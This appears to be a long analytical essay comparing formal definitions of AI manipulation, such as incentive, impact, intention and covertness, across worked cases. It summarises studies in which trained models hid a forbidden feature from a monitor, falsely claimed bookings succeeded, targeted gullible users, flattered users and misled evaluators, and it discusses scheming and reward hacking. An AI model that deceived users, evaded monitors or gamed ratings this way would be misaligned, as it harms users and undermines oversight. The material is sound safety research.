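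The test for the incentive is to replace the customer's belief with the one she would have had after the honest message. The score remains 8, because the manager gave it before the customer read anything. So the agent has no instrumental control incentive over her belief, and by the definition it isn't manipulating her. If a second agent is trained on actual sales, and the manager's forecasts are exactly right, it sends the same false warning to the same customers. Replacing their beliefs in the same way lowers sales from 8 to 5, so this agent has the incentive and counts as a manipulator.

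A language model that works out which falsehood will alarm a particular customer, because such falsehoods score well, largely determines what that customer is told. The defence that the manager manipulates the customers and the agent is only his instrument is therefore less convincing here than it would be for a printing press. Enlarging the diagram to include earlier customers doesn't help either. The manager may have learned from them what sells, in which case their changed beliefs influence his forecasts, but this agent's decisions never affected those customers.

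The same arrangement restores influence that path-specific objectives had removed. If the overseer is a mathematics teacher who scores each exercise by how much she expects it to help, the tutor has a reason to teach, even though its reward doesn't depend on what the student ends up believing. The definition correctly finds no manipulation in this case. But the tutor has the same diagram as the first sales agent, which deceives a person. The difference between the two agents lies entirely in what the overseer chooses to approve.

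### Aims that the training did not reward

A trained model may behave differently from what its reward would suggest, because it also carries over habits or goals from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues write in their introduction that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides for multi-step hacks, but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid them. They add that a model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged if developers succeed in giving it a character. Lindner likewise agreed with Filan that the method addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, not bad behaviour that a model brings with it.

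An agent's behaviour can diverge from what its training rewards, as an accident in the loan experiment shows. In one run, the researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned up to 1 point for referring to nationality, as much as for a correct decision. The ordinary agent still used nationality in its decisions and hid this from the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, and so hardly ever did what would have been rewarded.

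Hiding what it was doing reduced the agent's reward, although anybody watching would have inferred that it had something to gain by hiding it. The agent did have an incentive to get the information through, but not to conceal what it was doing. This is more awkward for the definition of manipulation than a freak accident, because a trained model reliably concealed something against its incentive. Shkolnikov's exploratory 2026 result about the insider tip is more tentative evidence for the same point.

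Another experiment shows that training incentives can override an existing habit. In the camera gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a fresh network needed to learn the intended behaviour, with similar results in all three runs. But this network hacked during training, where each attempt to block the camera scored worse than the alternative. Training is less able to remove an aim that produces well-scored actions throughout training.

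Approval might even encourage long-term aims. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to have motives for faking good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. He counts training on short episodes as a case of this if it is meant to produce long-term planning. MONA fits that description, since its overseer rewards single actions for their long-term benefits. But the overseer approves only plans that make sense to her, which should exclude the stranger ones. None of the MONA experiments measured whether models trained this way acquire more long-term aims than others.

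### What short-sighted training costs

A MONA agent cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merit. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's famous move would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. In the loan experiment, the agent scored 0.4 instead of the perfect 1 it could have reached by using nationality, and the researchers were glad to accept the lower score.

How much an agent loses depends on the overseer. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the reward that an expert would collect after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it chooses the action that would score best if the expert took over afterwards. The agent is therefore perfect if the expert is. The proof assumes an exact forecast of the expert's future reward.

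Heath also replaced ideal approval in the camera gridworld with a learned version. He trained two simple classifiers to predict the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking, and used the difference as approval. In his best run, the agent never got two boxes past the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. Heath points out that an agent which fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence of whether removing the incentive removed the behaviour. His runs were also very short, with 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed.

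Heath's work appears to be the only published experiment that builds directly on MONA, and it did not revisit the language model experiments. The evidence about language models therefore comes from one small 2024 model and two tasks with two steps each. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of their day. They warned that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, as theirs had in the loan task.

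One possible application Heath lists is recommender systems that gradually shift their users' preferences to get more engagement. He argues that a short horizon suits this problem, but that someone still has to build an approval signal that captures real value to the user. Clicks and watch time are inadequate signals. Surveys might replace them, but the system may already have shifted the preferences of the users who answer.

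## Chatbots rewarded by the users they talk to

When a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, the person who rates a reply has just read it. Helpful and manipulative replies both usually earn their ratings by changing what the user believes or how she feels. For example, a user who asks why her printer has stopped working wants the reply to change what she believes about the printer.

Three paths lead from a reply to a reward:

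- reply → rating
- reply → user's beliefs and feelings → rating
- reply → user's beliefs and feelings → later conversations → later ratings

The direct path covers what the user would like about the reply even if it didn't change her mind, such as its agreement with what she already thinks. For the click recommender, this path covered the service the designers intended, but a chatbot helps users mostly by changing what they believe.

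### What each cut removes

Suppose a user with a cold plans to take leftover antibiotics and asks a chatbot whether they will help. They won't, because viruses cause colds. The table gives invented ratings out of ten for three possible replies.

| Reply | Her rating now | Her rating now, with her old belief held fixed | Her rating a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that antibiotics will help | 6 | 6 | 3 |
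| Explains convincingly why they won't | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Promises that a useless spray will cure her overnight | 9 | 4 | 1 |

A chatbot that maximises her real rating recommends the spray. If a path-specific objective removes the reward for changing her beliefs, the chatbot maximises the second column of ratings instead and tells her to take the antibiotics. The lie and the explanation both worked by changing her mind, so they lose most of their value, and agreeing with her scores highest. In the reporting game, where influence was the signaller's only source of reward, the same change to the objective left the agent indifferent. Here it produces a chatbot that flatters her. The incentive-based definition does not count this as manipulation, because the chatbot gains nothing from what she ends up believing.

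Designers could also stop rewarding the chatbot for effects that work through the user's feelings, such as her pleasure at hearing agreement. But then hardly anything she values in a reply would earn a reward.

Cutting the path to later conversations means rewarding each reply only by its own rating, as MONA does for single actions. The chatbot then has no incentive to win the user's trust this week in order to exploit it next week. The choice in the table doesn't change, because the user would rate any of the three replies immediately.

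Designers can also have a doctor rate the replies instead of the user. The doctor would give the explanation the highest score, and the chatbot could no longer increase its reward by exploiting this user's hopes and fears. But the doctor's belief about the reply now lies on the path to the reward.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and adjusted the model towards replies that users had rated well and away from those they had rated poorly.

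| Setting | Replies per conversation | What earns approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | support for a harmful wish the user already has | to encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | 2 | the impression that all is well | to claim a booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | 2 | a good experience after trying it | to leave out the risks |
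| Political questions | 1 | agreement | to endorse even extreme views |

The model had been safety-trained and almost always behaved well at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The incentive-based definition fits the booking case well. If the user believed what an honest reply would have led her to believe, she would not approve, so her false belief is a means to reward. The definition fits the political case less well, because the user already holds her opinion and approves of a chatbot that agrees with it. A designer who protected her political opinions from the chatbot's influence would not remove this flattery.

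In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares. It also didn't depend on telling the model that these users were gullible, since other differences in their backgrounds worked as well.

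A few users are enough because the chatbot can target them without losing approval from the others. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone earns 2 thumbs-up, and one that gives everyone sound advice earns 98. If it encourages only the 2 and gives the rest sound advice, it earns all 100. A developer who watches the average sees approval rise from 98 to 100 per cent.

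Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading her situation. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence of what the model is trying to do.

### Safeguards that changed the behaviour without ending it

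One safeguard was to mix examples from standard safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The models did score better on public tests for flattery and toxicity, which could mislead a developer about how safe they were. Without this safeguard, the model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same on these tests as the original model.

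Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that trained the model against the rejected replies. The judges often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had removed the reward for an obvious lie but not the path from the user's impression to her approval, so the model could still be rewarded for subtler influence.

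In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies. The model still learned to produce them, because it trained on borderline replies that the judge let through and generalised from these to more harmful ones. A judge can therefore fail as a safeguard even if it is right about nearly every conversation it removes.

### Flattery in released chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, including those to memory and the use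 of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

User ratings also affected the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it, and OpenAI released it because of those results. Removing the ratings from training would not have stopped them from affecting this decision. OpenAI's decision resembles that of the company which keeps the best-earning of its ten recommenders.

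In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if flattery eventually drove users away. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports some evidence against that. Participants who talked to a flattering model trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher than those who talked to a less flattering one. The result held for both hypothetical and live conversations. An intention stated after one session may not predict months of use. But if people do come back, a system that counts return visits will reward flattery more heavily than one that scores each reply separately.

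Other developers also found that training on user ratings can produce odd habits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to attract more "Love Reactions" from users. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent with a moderate weight on these reactions and to 2.8 per cent with a heavy one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, offers an explanation: users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say goodnight. A model trained to predict approval therefore gives goodbyes a high score even if they don't make anyone happier. In the same way, the matchmaking model could attribute spending to a player's skill when her ranking of the weapons caused it.

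*CharacterFlywheel* treats predictions of user reactions as unsuitable for a direct training reward and uses them only to help rank candidate replies. This weakens the pressure towards flattery but doesn't remove it if the chatbot then learns from the highest-ranked replies.

### Asking somebody else to rate

Outside raters have a clear advantage because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is a rater who holds the conversation herself, since she reveals information about herself as she types.

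In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well such general tricks work on real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to get high scores from a reward model that imitates human judgments. For the question-answering task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. In each task, the evaluators saw outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each output.

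| Training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating evaluators who had no time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, imitating users' choices on the Chatbot Arena website | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's outputs, which is worse than chance. Time pressure explains part of this, since evaluators were already wrong 42.9 per cent of the time before training. The imperfect reward was also a large part of the problem. Wen and colleagues trained other models on whether the output was actually correct, and when those models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

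The programming result is a problem for the incentive-based definition. Programs earned reward by passing two simple tests, so no person's belief lay on the path from program to reward. Under the definition, the model had no incentive to influence evaluators' beliefs, yet they approved many more of its faulty programs. Wen and colleagues chose simple tests because evaluators in a pilot study checked programs with about two such tests. The reward therefore rose with whatever would convince an evaluator, as it did for the sales agent trained on its manager's forecasts.

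In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether raters prefer replies that agree with the user. They compared preferred and rejected replies in three large collections of human judgments, measuring the chance that the preferred reply agrees more with the user than the rejected one, minus the chance that it agrees less. They separated warranted agreement from agreement with claims that should be corrected.

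| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | users of an open website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For invalid moral claims, it is much stronger among the website's users than among the annotators. This is consistent with outside raters being helpful, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, which could explain the gap.

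Training can greatly magnify a weak preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses training that maximises a learned reward $\hat r$ while penalising departures from a starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy for this objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the starting model agrees with an invalid moral claim half the time and corrects it half the time. If ties count as half a win, the agreeing reply wins 61.7 per cent of comparisons on Chatbot Arena. In the usual model of pairwise choice, this gives it a reward advantage of $\ln(0.617/0.383)\approx 0.48$. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained model agrees 99 per cent of the time. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives 39 per cent. Real training involves many other features of replies, and Bhattacharjee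 and colleagues didn't train models on these collections, so the calculation only shows how much could depend on who does the rating.

### Judges that follow a rubric

Designers can replace human raters with a language model that grades replies by written criteria. The reward then no longer depends on what a person believes, but the criteria may still favour flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Without mentioning flattery, they asked another model to write a grading rubric for each. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate" users' views, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

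They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps on each rubric and, separately, on one that favoured the opposite value. The models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test conversations after training on the selected values, compared with 36.9 per cent for their opposites and 37.9 per cent for a neutral judge. The gap between a value and its opposite was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Among randomly chosen values, some led to more inappropriate agreement than their opposites and others led to less.

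These effects are small, although the rubrics were chosen to produce them. Even the model trained with the neutral judge agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time, so a badly worded rubric can add to flattery, but most of the flattery in this model had another source.

### Rating a reply after its consequences

Only the last column of the antibiotics table, in which the user rates the advice a week later, favours the explanation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on such ratings without waiting or exposing anyone to real harm. After the user acts on the chatbot's advice, a language model simulates what happens next, and the user or another evaluator rates the advice after seeing the simulated outcome.

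The difference lies in whose prediction counts. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world and $U$ how well things turn out for her. An immediate rating uses her own belief $b^H$ about the world, while a hindsight rating uses the simulator's prediction $P^W$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)]\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}[U(s,z)].$$

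Raising her hopes no longer raises the score directly, because the path from her expectations to the rating is gone. Her state of mind $z$ still appears in $U$ because it determines what she does. Her beliefs therefore still affect the score through her decision and its outcome, so an adviser that helps her decide well still earns a reward.

In the main setting, a shopping assistant answered questions about three products whose features a simulated customer couldn't see. Liang and colleagues scored a purchase at −1 if it lacked the feature she needed, and otherwise at the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Buying nothing scored 0. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, her satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did,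 whereas an assistant trained on hindsight ratings told her that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios.

| Training | Rating right after the chat, out of 5 | Rating after learning the outcome | True score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

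People rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the chat, so a company that looked only at those ratings could not have told the two assistants apart.

By the graphical criterion, the better assistant still has an instrumental control incentive over the customer's belief, because replacing her belief would change what she buys and therefore the rating. False claims became rarer even though the incentive that defines manipulation remained, which counts against the definition. The programming experiment counts against it for the opposite reason, because people were misled there without any incentive over their beliefs.

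Hindsight ratings can still reward some harmful influence. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not find out if an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. The booking model learned to do something similar after its judge had blocked the lie. An assistant could also persuade someone to want an expensive feature that she will later be pleased to own. The simulator must not have access to the conversation, because the assistant's claims could then shape the outcome it predicts.

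Farquhar and colleagues object in the MONA paper that hindsight feedback makes the reward depend on outcomes, which encourages multi-step reward hacking. Their evidence is the version of the loan experiment in which a frozen model's decision served as approval. They recommend keeping ratings that depend only on foresight and addressing flattery, which takes only one step, with other methods such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they could not judge reliably alone.

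Their objection matters most for an agent that can arrange the outcomes people will judge it by, such as one that also writes the reviews a customer reads after her purchase. The shopping assistant, however, only answers a few questions. The harm in the experiments by Williams and colleagues took one or two replies, and foresight ratings would not have removed it unless the rater saw through those replies.

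Training could use real consequences instead of simulated ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result, and notes that a returned item or cancelled booking can reveal a problem later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so that designers can reward some and penalise others. But these signals also depend partly on what users believe, since a customer who is convinced that her television has 8K resolution won't return it.

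### Conversations with many turns

Williams and colleagues expected manipulation to become more effective when chatbots are trained to optimize reward over more future steps. In their exploratory runs, training over up to ten steps did not clearly increase harm compared with one or two. But training was unstable, so these runs are weak evidence about what would happen with a better method.

Training over many turns has since become more practical. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from records of real conversations. At every turn, these users produce private thoughts and rate the assistant. The ratings worked as well for training as rewards from separate judge models and needed less than half the computing power. With these ratings as the reward, the path to the reward again runs through the user's reaction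 at each turn.

Simulated users may be poor evidence of how flattery develops in real conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds that when real people talk to a model, flattery from either side tends to be followed by more from the other. Simulated users instead flatter heavily from their first response, and the model becomes less flattering in its next turn. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss an escalation that would occur with real people.

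Models also adapt to users without any new ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of her. Placing her profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34 per cent of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent when she seemed open to it. None of the models was learning from these users, so removing a rating from future training might leave much of this behaviour unchanged.

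### How easily a conversation changes beliefs

Path-specific training also relies on users' beliefs being stable. Experiments on social media feeds found small effects, but conversation can be far more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems shifted their ratings about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and elite debaters shifted them about 8 points more. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

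The researchers told these systems to persuade, so the results show that beliefs are manipulable, which is different from being unstable. How the systems persuaded is more relevant to stability. Their advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than coached debaters.

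A chatbot that aims only to be thorough also supplies a lot of information, so it may change political views as a side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which ordinary conversations with chatbots had this effect. Whether this harms anyone depends on the information, since people often consult an adviser hoping to change their minds for good reasons.

Trust in the chatbot itself seems less stable. In the study of flattering models, a single conversation raised people's confidence in the model's competence and integrity. A chatbot rewarded only for how much its current reply pleases the user would have no incentive to build that trust, but it would still gain it, and the user would be more likely to believe its next mistake.

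## Whether other definitions of manipulation classify the cases better

In several of the cases so far, systems changed what people believed or liked without any instrumental control incentive to do so. The mathematics tutor had the incentive, yet hardly anyone would call its lessons manipulation. A rival definition is an improvement only if it handles these cases better without going wrong elsewhere. Six cases allow a comparison:

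- A recommender with a frozen preference model shows panda posts, which the user would have clicked with probability 0.55 anyway, and her tastes change.
- A matchmaking algorithm whose score leaves out changes in how players rank weapons still picks the mace opponent, because of a correlated variable. Beginners overrate the mace and overpay for it.
- A weak signaller defends because it prefers to, and its opponent wrongly concludes that it is strong.
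- A mathematics tutor earns reward by changing what students believe. Path-specific training would end its teaching, as it ended honest reports in the reporting game.
- A sales agent sends customers a false warning of shortage because its manager scores such messages highly.
- A companion chatbot that earns reward for long conversations tells a user who wants to log off that it will be lonely all evening. She knows it says this to keep her talking, but feels guilty and stays.

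The last case is invented, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) calls guilt trips a classic example of manipulation that the victim can see. Most people would probably say that the matchmaker, the sales agent and the companion chatbot manipulate, and that the tutor doesn't. They would disagree with each other about the recommender and the signaller.

### Impact incentives

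Carey's impact incentive drops the requirement that the influence must benefit the agent. It compares the agent with a baseline policy $\pi'$, using a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c$. There is an impact incentive on a variable $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X_{\pi},X_{\pi'})\big]>c,$$

where $X_\pi$ is the value that $X$ takes under $\pi$. Take cat posts as the baseline, and let the distance be 1 if the user's opinion of pandas differs between the two policies and 0 if it doesn't. The panda posts change the opinions of 55 per cent of users, so the expected distance is 0.55, and the recommender has an impact incentive for any threshold below that.

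A diagram with one decision permits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to $X$ and from the decision to a utility node. The two paths can be separate. If the decision cannot reach $X$, $X$ is the same under every policy. If the decision cannot reach any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not change $X$.

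All six systems have an impact incentive, given natural baselines such as an honest product description for the sales agent and no lessons for the tutor. The definition therefore counts as manipulation the drift that the incentive-based definition misses, but it also counts teaching as manipulation. Its results also depend heavily on the baseline. If the site has always shown pandas and we use that as the baseline, the distance is 0 and the recommender has no impact.

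Impact incentives depend less on how we draw the diagram than instrumental control incentives do. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, which estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive over the future state of the world. If the node is the learned estimate, the diagram doesn't permit one, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action. Both diagrams describe the same machine, and both permit an impact incentive. Carey notes that any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the machine's objective whichever diagram we use.

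Carey doesn't present impact incentives as a definition of manipulation. He recommends path-specific objectives to prevent intentional manipulation, and impact penalties when designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent any drift. His example is a recommender that suppresses extremist content from politically motivated creators. That recommender would protect its users from other people's influence.

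### Two tests of intention

Carey credits the usual formal test of intention to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) and to *The Reasons that Agents Act*. This is the test from the signalling games, which asks whether a worse policy would have done as well if the outcome had been guaranteed. Carey calls it additive intent and adds a reverse test, subtractive intent, which asks whether the agent's own policy would have done as badly as the alternative if it had lost only its influence on $X$. With $\pi$ as the agent's policy and $\pi'$ as the worse alternative, the new condition is

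$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{X_{\pi'}}]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}].$$

Again, $X$ can be a set of variables, but no smaller set may satisfy the condition.

The panda example shows how much the choice of test matters. The table shows the results of applying both tests to the user's opinion of pandas, assuming that liking pandas doesn't affect how often she clicks on cats.

| | Real clicks, first click 0.4 | Real clicks, first click 0.55 | Frozen model, first click 0.55 |
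|---|---|---|---|
| Panda posts | 2.0 | 2.75 | 1.16 |
| Panda posts, with the opinion cat posts would leave | 0.66 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cat posts, with the opinion panda posts would leave | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Instrumental control incentive | yes | yes | no |
| Additive intent | no | no | no |
| Subtractive intent | yes | no | no |

The first column is Holtman's original recommender, which shows pandas only because they change the user's mind. But by the additive test, it does not intend to change the user's mind. A user who has come to love pandas is no more likely to click on cats, so guaranteeing the new opinion doesn't make the alternative do any better, and mixed sequences also fall short of 2.0.

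The test works better on a burglar who disables an alarm than on the recommender. If the alarm were certain to be off, breaking in without touching it would be just as good, so he intended to disable it. But the recommender can't exploit the user's new opinion without also producing it, because the same posts do both.

Subtractive intent gives the expected answer in the first column. It is absent in the second, where the recommender gains from the change in the user but would have shown her pandas anyway. If the designers use the alternative as the default action, path-specific training compares the same two numbers as the test for subtractive intent. Ties aside, an agent with two options therefore has subtractive intent exactly when removing the incentive would change its choice. This makes the test a better guide to what the training will achieve than the presence of an incentive.

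However, neither test classifies the six cases better than the incentive-based definition does. Carey proves that subtractive intent has the same graphical criterion as additive intent, so cutting the path rules out both. By both tests, the tutor intends its students to learn and the companion chatbot intends its user to feel guilty, while the other four systems intend no influence on anyone's beliefs or tastes.

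If the definition also requires a false belief, as the definition of deception from the signalling games does, it doesn't count the tutor as manipulative. But it still fails to count the sales agent, whose score doesn't depend on what the customer decides, and it fails to count the companion chatbot because its user isn't deceived.

Carroll and colleagues discuss two ideas that might identify more cases of manipulation. One builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a similar experiment could measure intent. If we count retraining as part of the system, the matchmaker would adapt, but the recommender with a first click of 0.55 wouldn't. The sales agent would also adapt, provided that its manager learns from sales and revises his forecasts. But the tutor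 would adapt too, and retraining a large system to run the test is expensive.

The other idea comes from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. This describes path-specific agents well, because their designers built them to ignore their effect on the protected variable. But we usually call people reckless only if they know of a risk and take it anyway. An agent that plans with a model that omits the risk may not be reckless, though designers who know that the variable is unstable might be.

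### Covertness

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't.

The companion chatbot doesn't fit this scheme. Its user knows what it is doing and resents it, so under the scheme it should count as coercive. But Carroll and colleagues also cite a definition of coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one, and logging off is still an acceptable choice for the user. The chatbot's pressure is therefore neither covert nor coercive, yet most people would call it manipulation.

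The word "attempting" is also a problem. If an attempt requires intention, the matchmaker does not attempt to change how players rank weapons, so there is no attempt for the players to be unaware of. The covertness definition then misses every case that the tests of intention miss. If the definition requires only that the person not notice the influence, the matchmaker, the sales agent, the signaller and the recommender all count as manipulative.

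Whether the tutor counts as manipulative depends on what its students need to know about it. They know that it is teaching them, but probably not how it orders the exercises. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether ignorance of a system's decision procedure, its training or even its existence should matter. Awareness is also hard to measure, since asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

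### Harm

Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. Under this definition, the player who buys the mace is harmed, since she would have paid 5 instead of 20 for an equally good weapon. The signaller's opponent is also harmed, by losing the chance to attack. The tutor harms nobody if its lessons are accurate.

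The other verdicts depend on how things turn out for the person, which arguably shouldn't matter to a definition of manipulation. A customer may be delighted with a product she bought because of a false warning. The companion chatbot's user may have a pleasant evening or lose sleep before an exam. The recommender's user may gain a hobby from panda posts or a gambling habit from slot-machine games.

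Carroll and colleagues add that some manipulation looks beneficial. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change it. Some would say this still harms people by overriding their deliberation, but then we can't use harm to recognise manipulation, because we first have to decide whether that kind of influence is objectionable.

Judging an agent by its overall effect on a person can also miss manipulation. Carey describes an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. The person is better off on balance, so the agent can satisfy the conditions that Carey proposes for keeping AI systems under human control.

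Designers could leave the judgment to users. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform, or asking them afterwards whether they approve of a change in themselves. But platforms may not like the answers people give in advance, and users may approve of a change afterwards because the system has changed them.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

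Carroll and colleagues take three philosophical accounts of manipulation from a survey by Robert Noggle. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, the second as trickery that gives her a faulty belief or emotion, and the third as pressure to do what the manipulator wants.

Defining manipulation as bypassing reason fits subliminal images well but the present cases poorly. The beginner who loses to the mace and the customer who reads about a shortage both reason, but from misleading evidence. The definition arguably covers the panda posts if the user comes to like pandas merely through exposure, and the guilt trip if guilt works without reflection. It may also be too broad, since graphic warnings about smoking work largely through emotion but, as Carroll and colleagues note, aren't clearly manipulative.

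Defining manipulation as trickery classifies the cases better, because the matchmaker and the sales agent produce false beliefs while the tutor produces true ones. The signaller's case depends on whether someone can trick others without trying to. The guilt trip is trickery only if unwarranted guilt counts as a faulty emotion. Trickery doesn't require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who keeps a person off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes.

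Pressure clearly covers the guilt trip. It may also cover the false shortage, since the customer feels she has to hurry, though she feels this only because she believes the lie.

### The cases side by side

| Definition | Panda posts | Mace match | Weak signaller | Tutor | Sales agent | Guilt trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Impact incentive | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
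| Intention, either test | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Intention and a false belief | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Adaptation after retraining | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Covertness, as unnoticed influence | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes | no |
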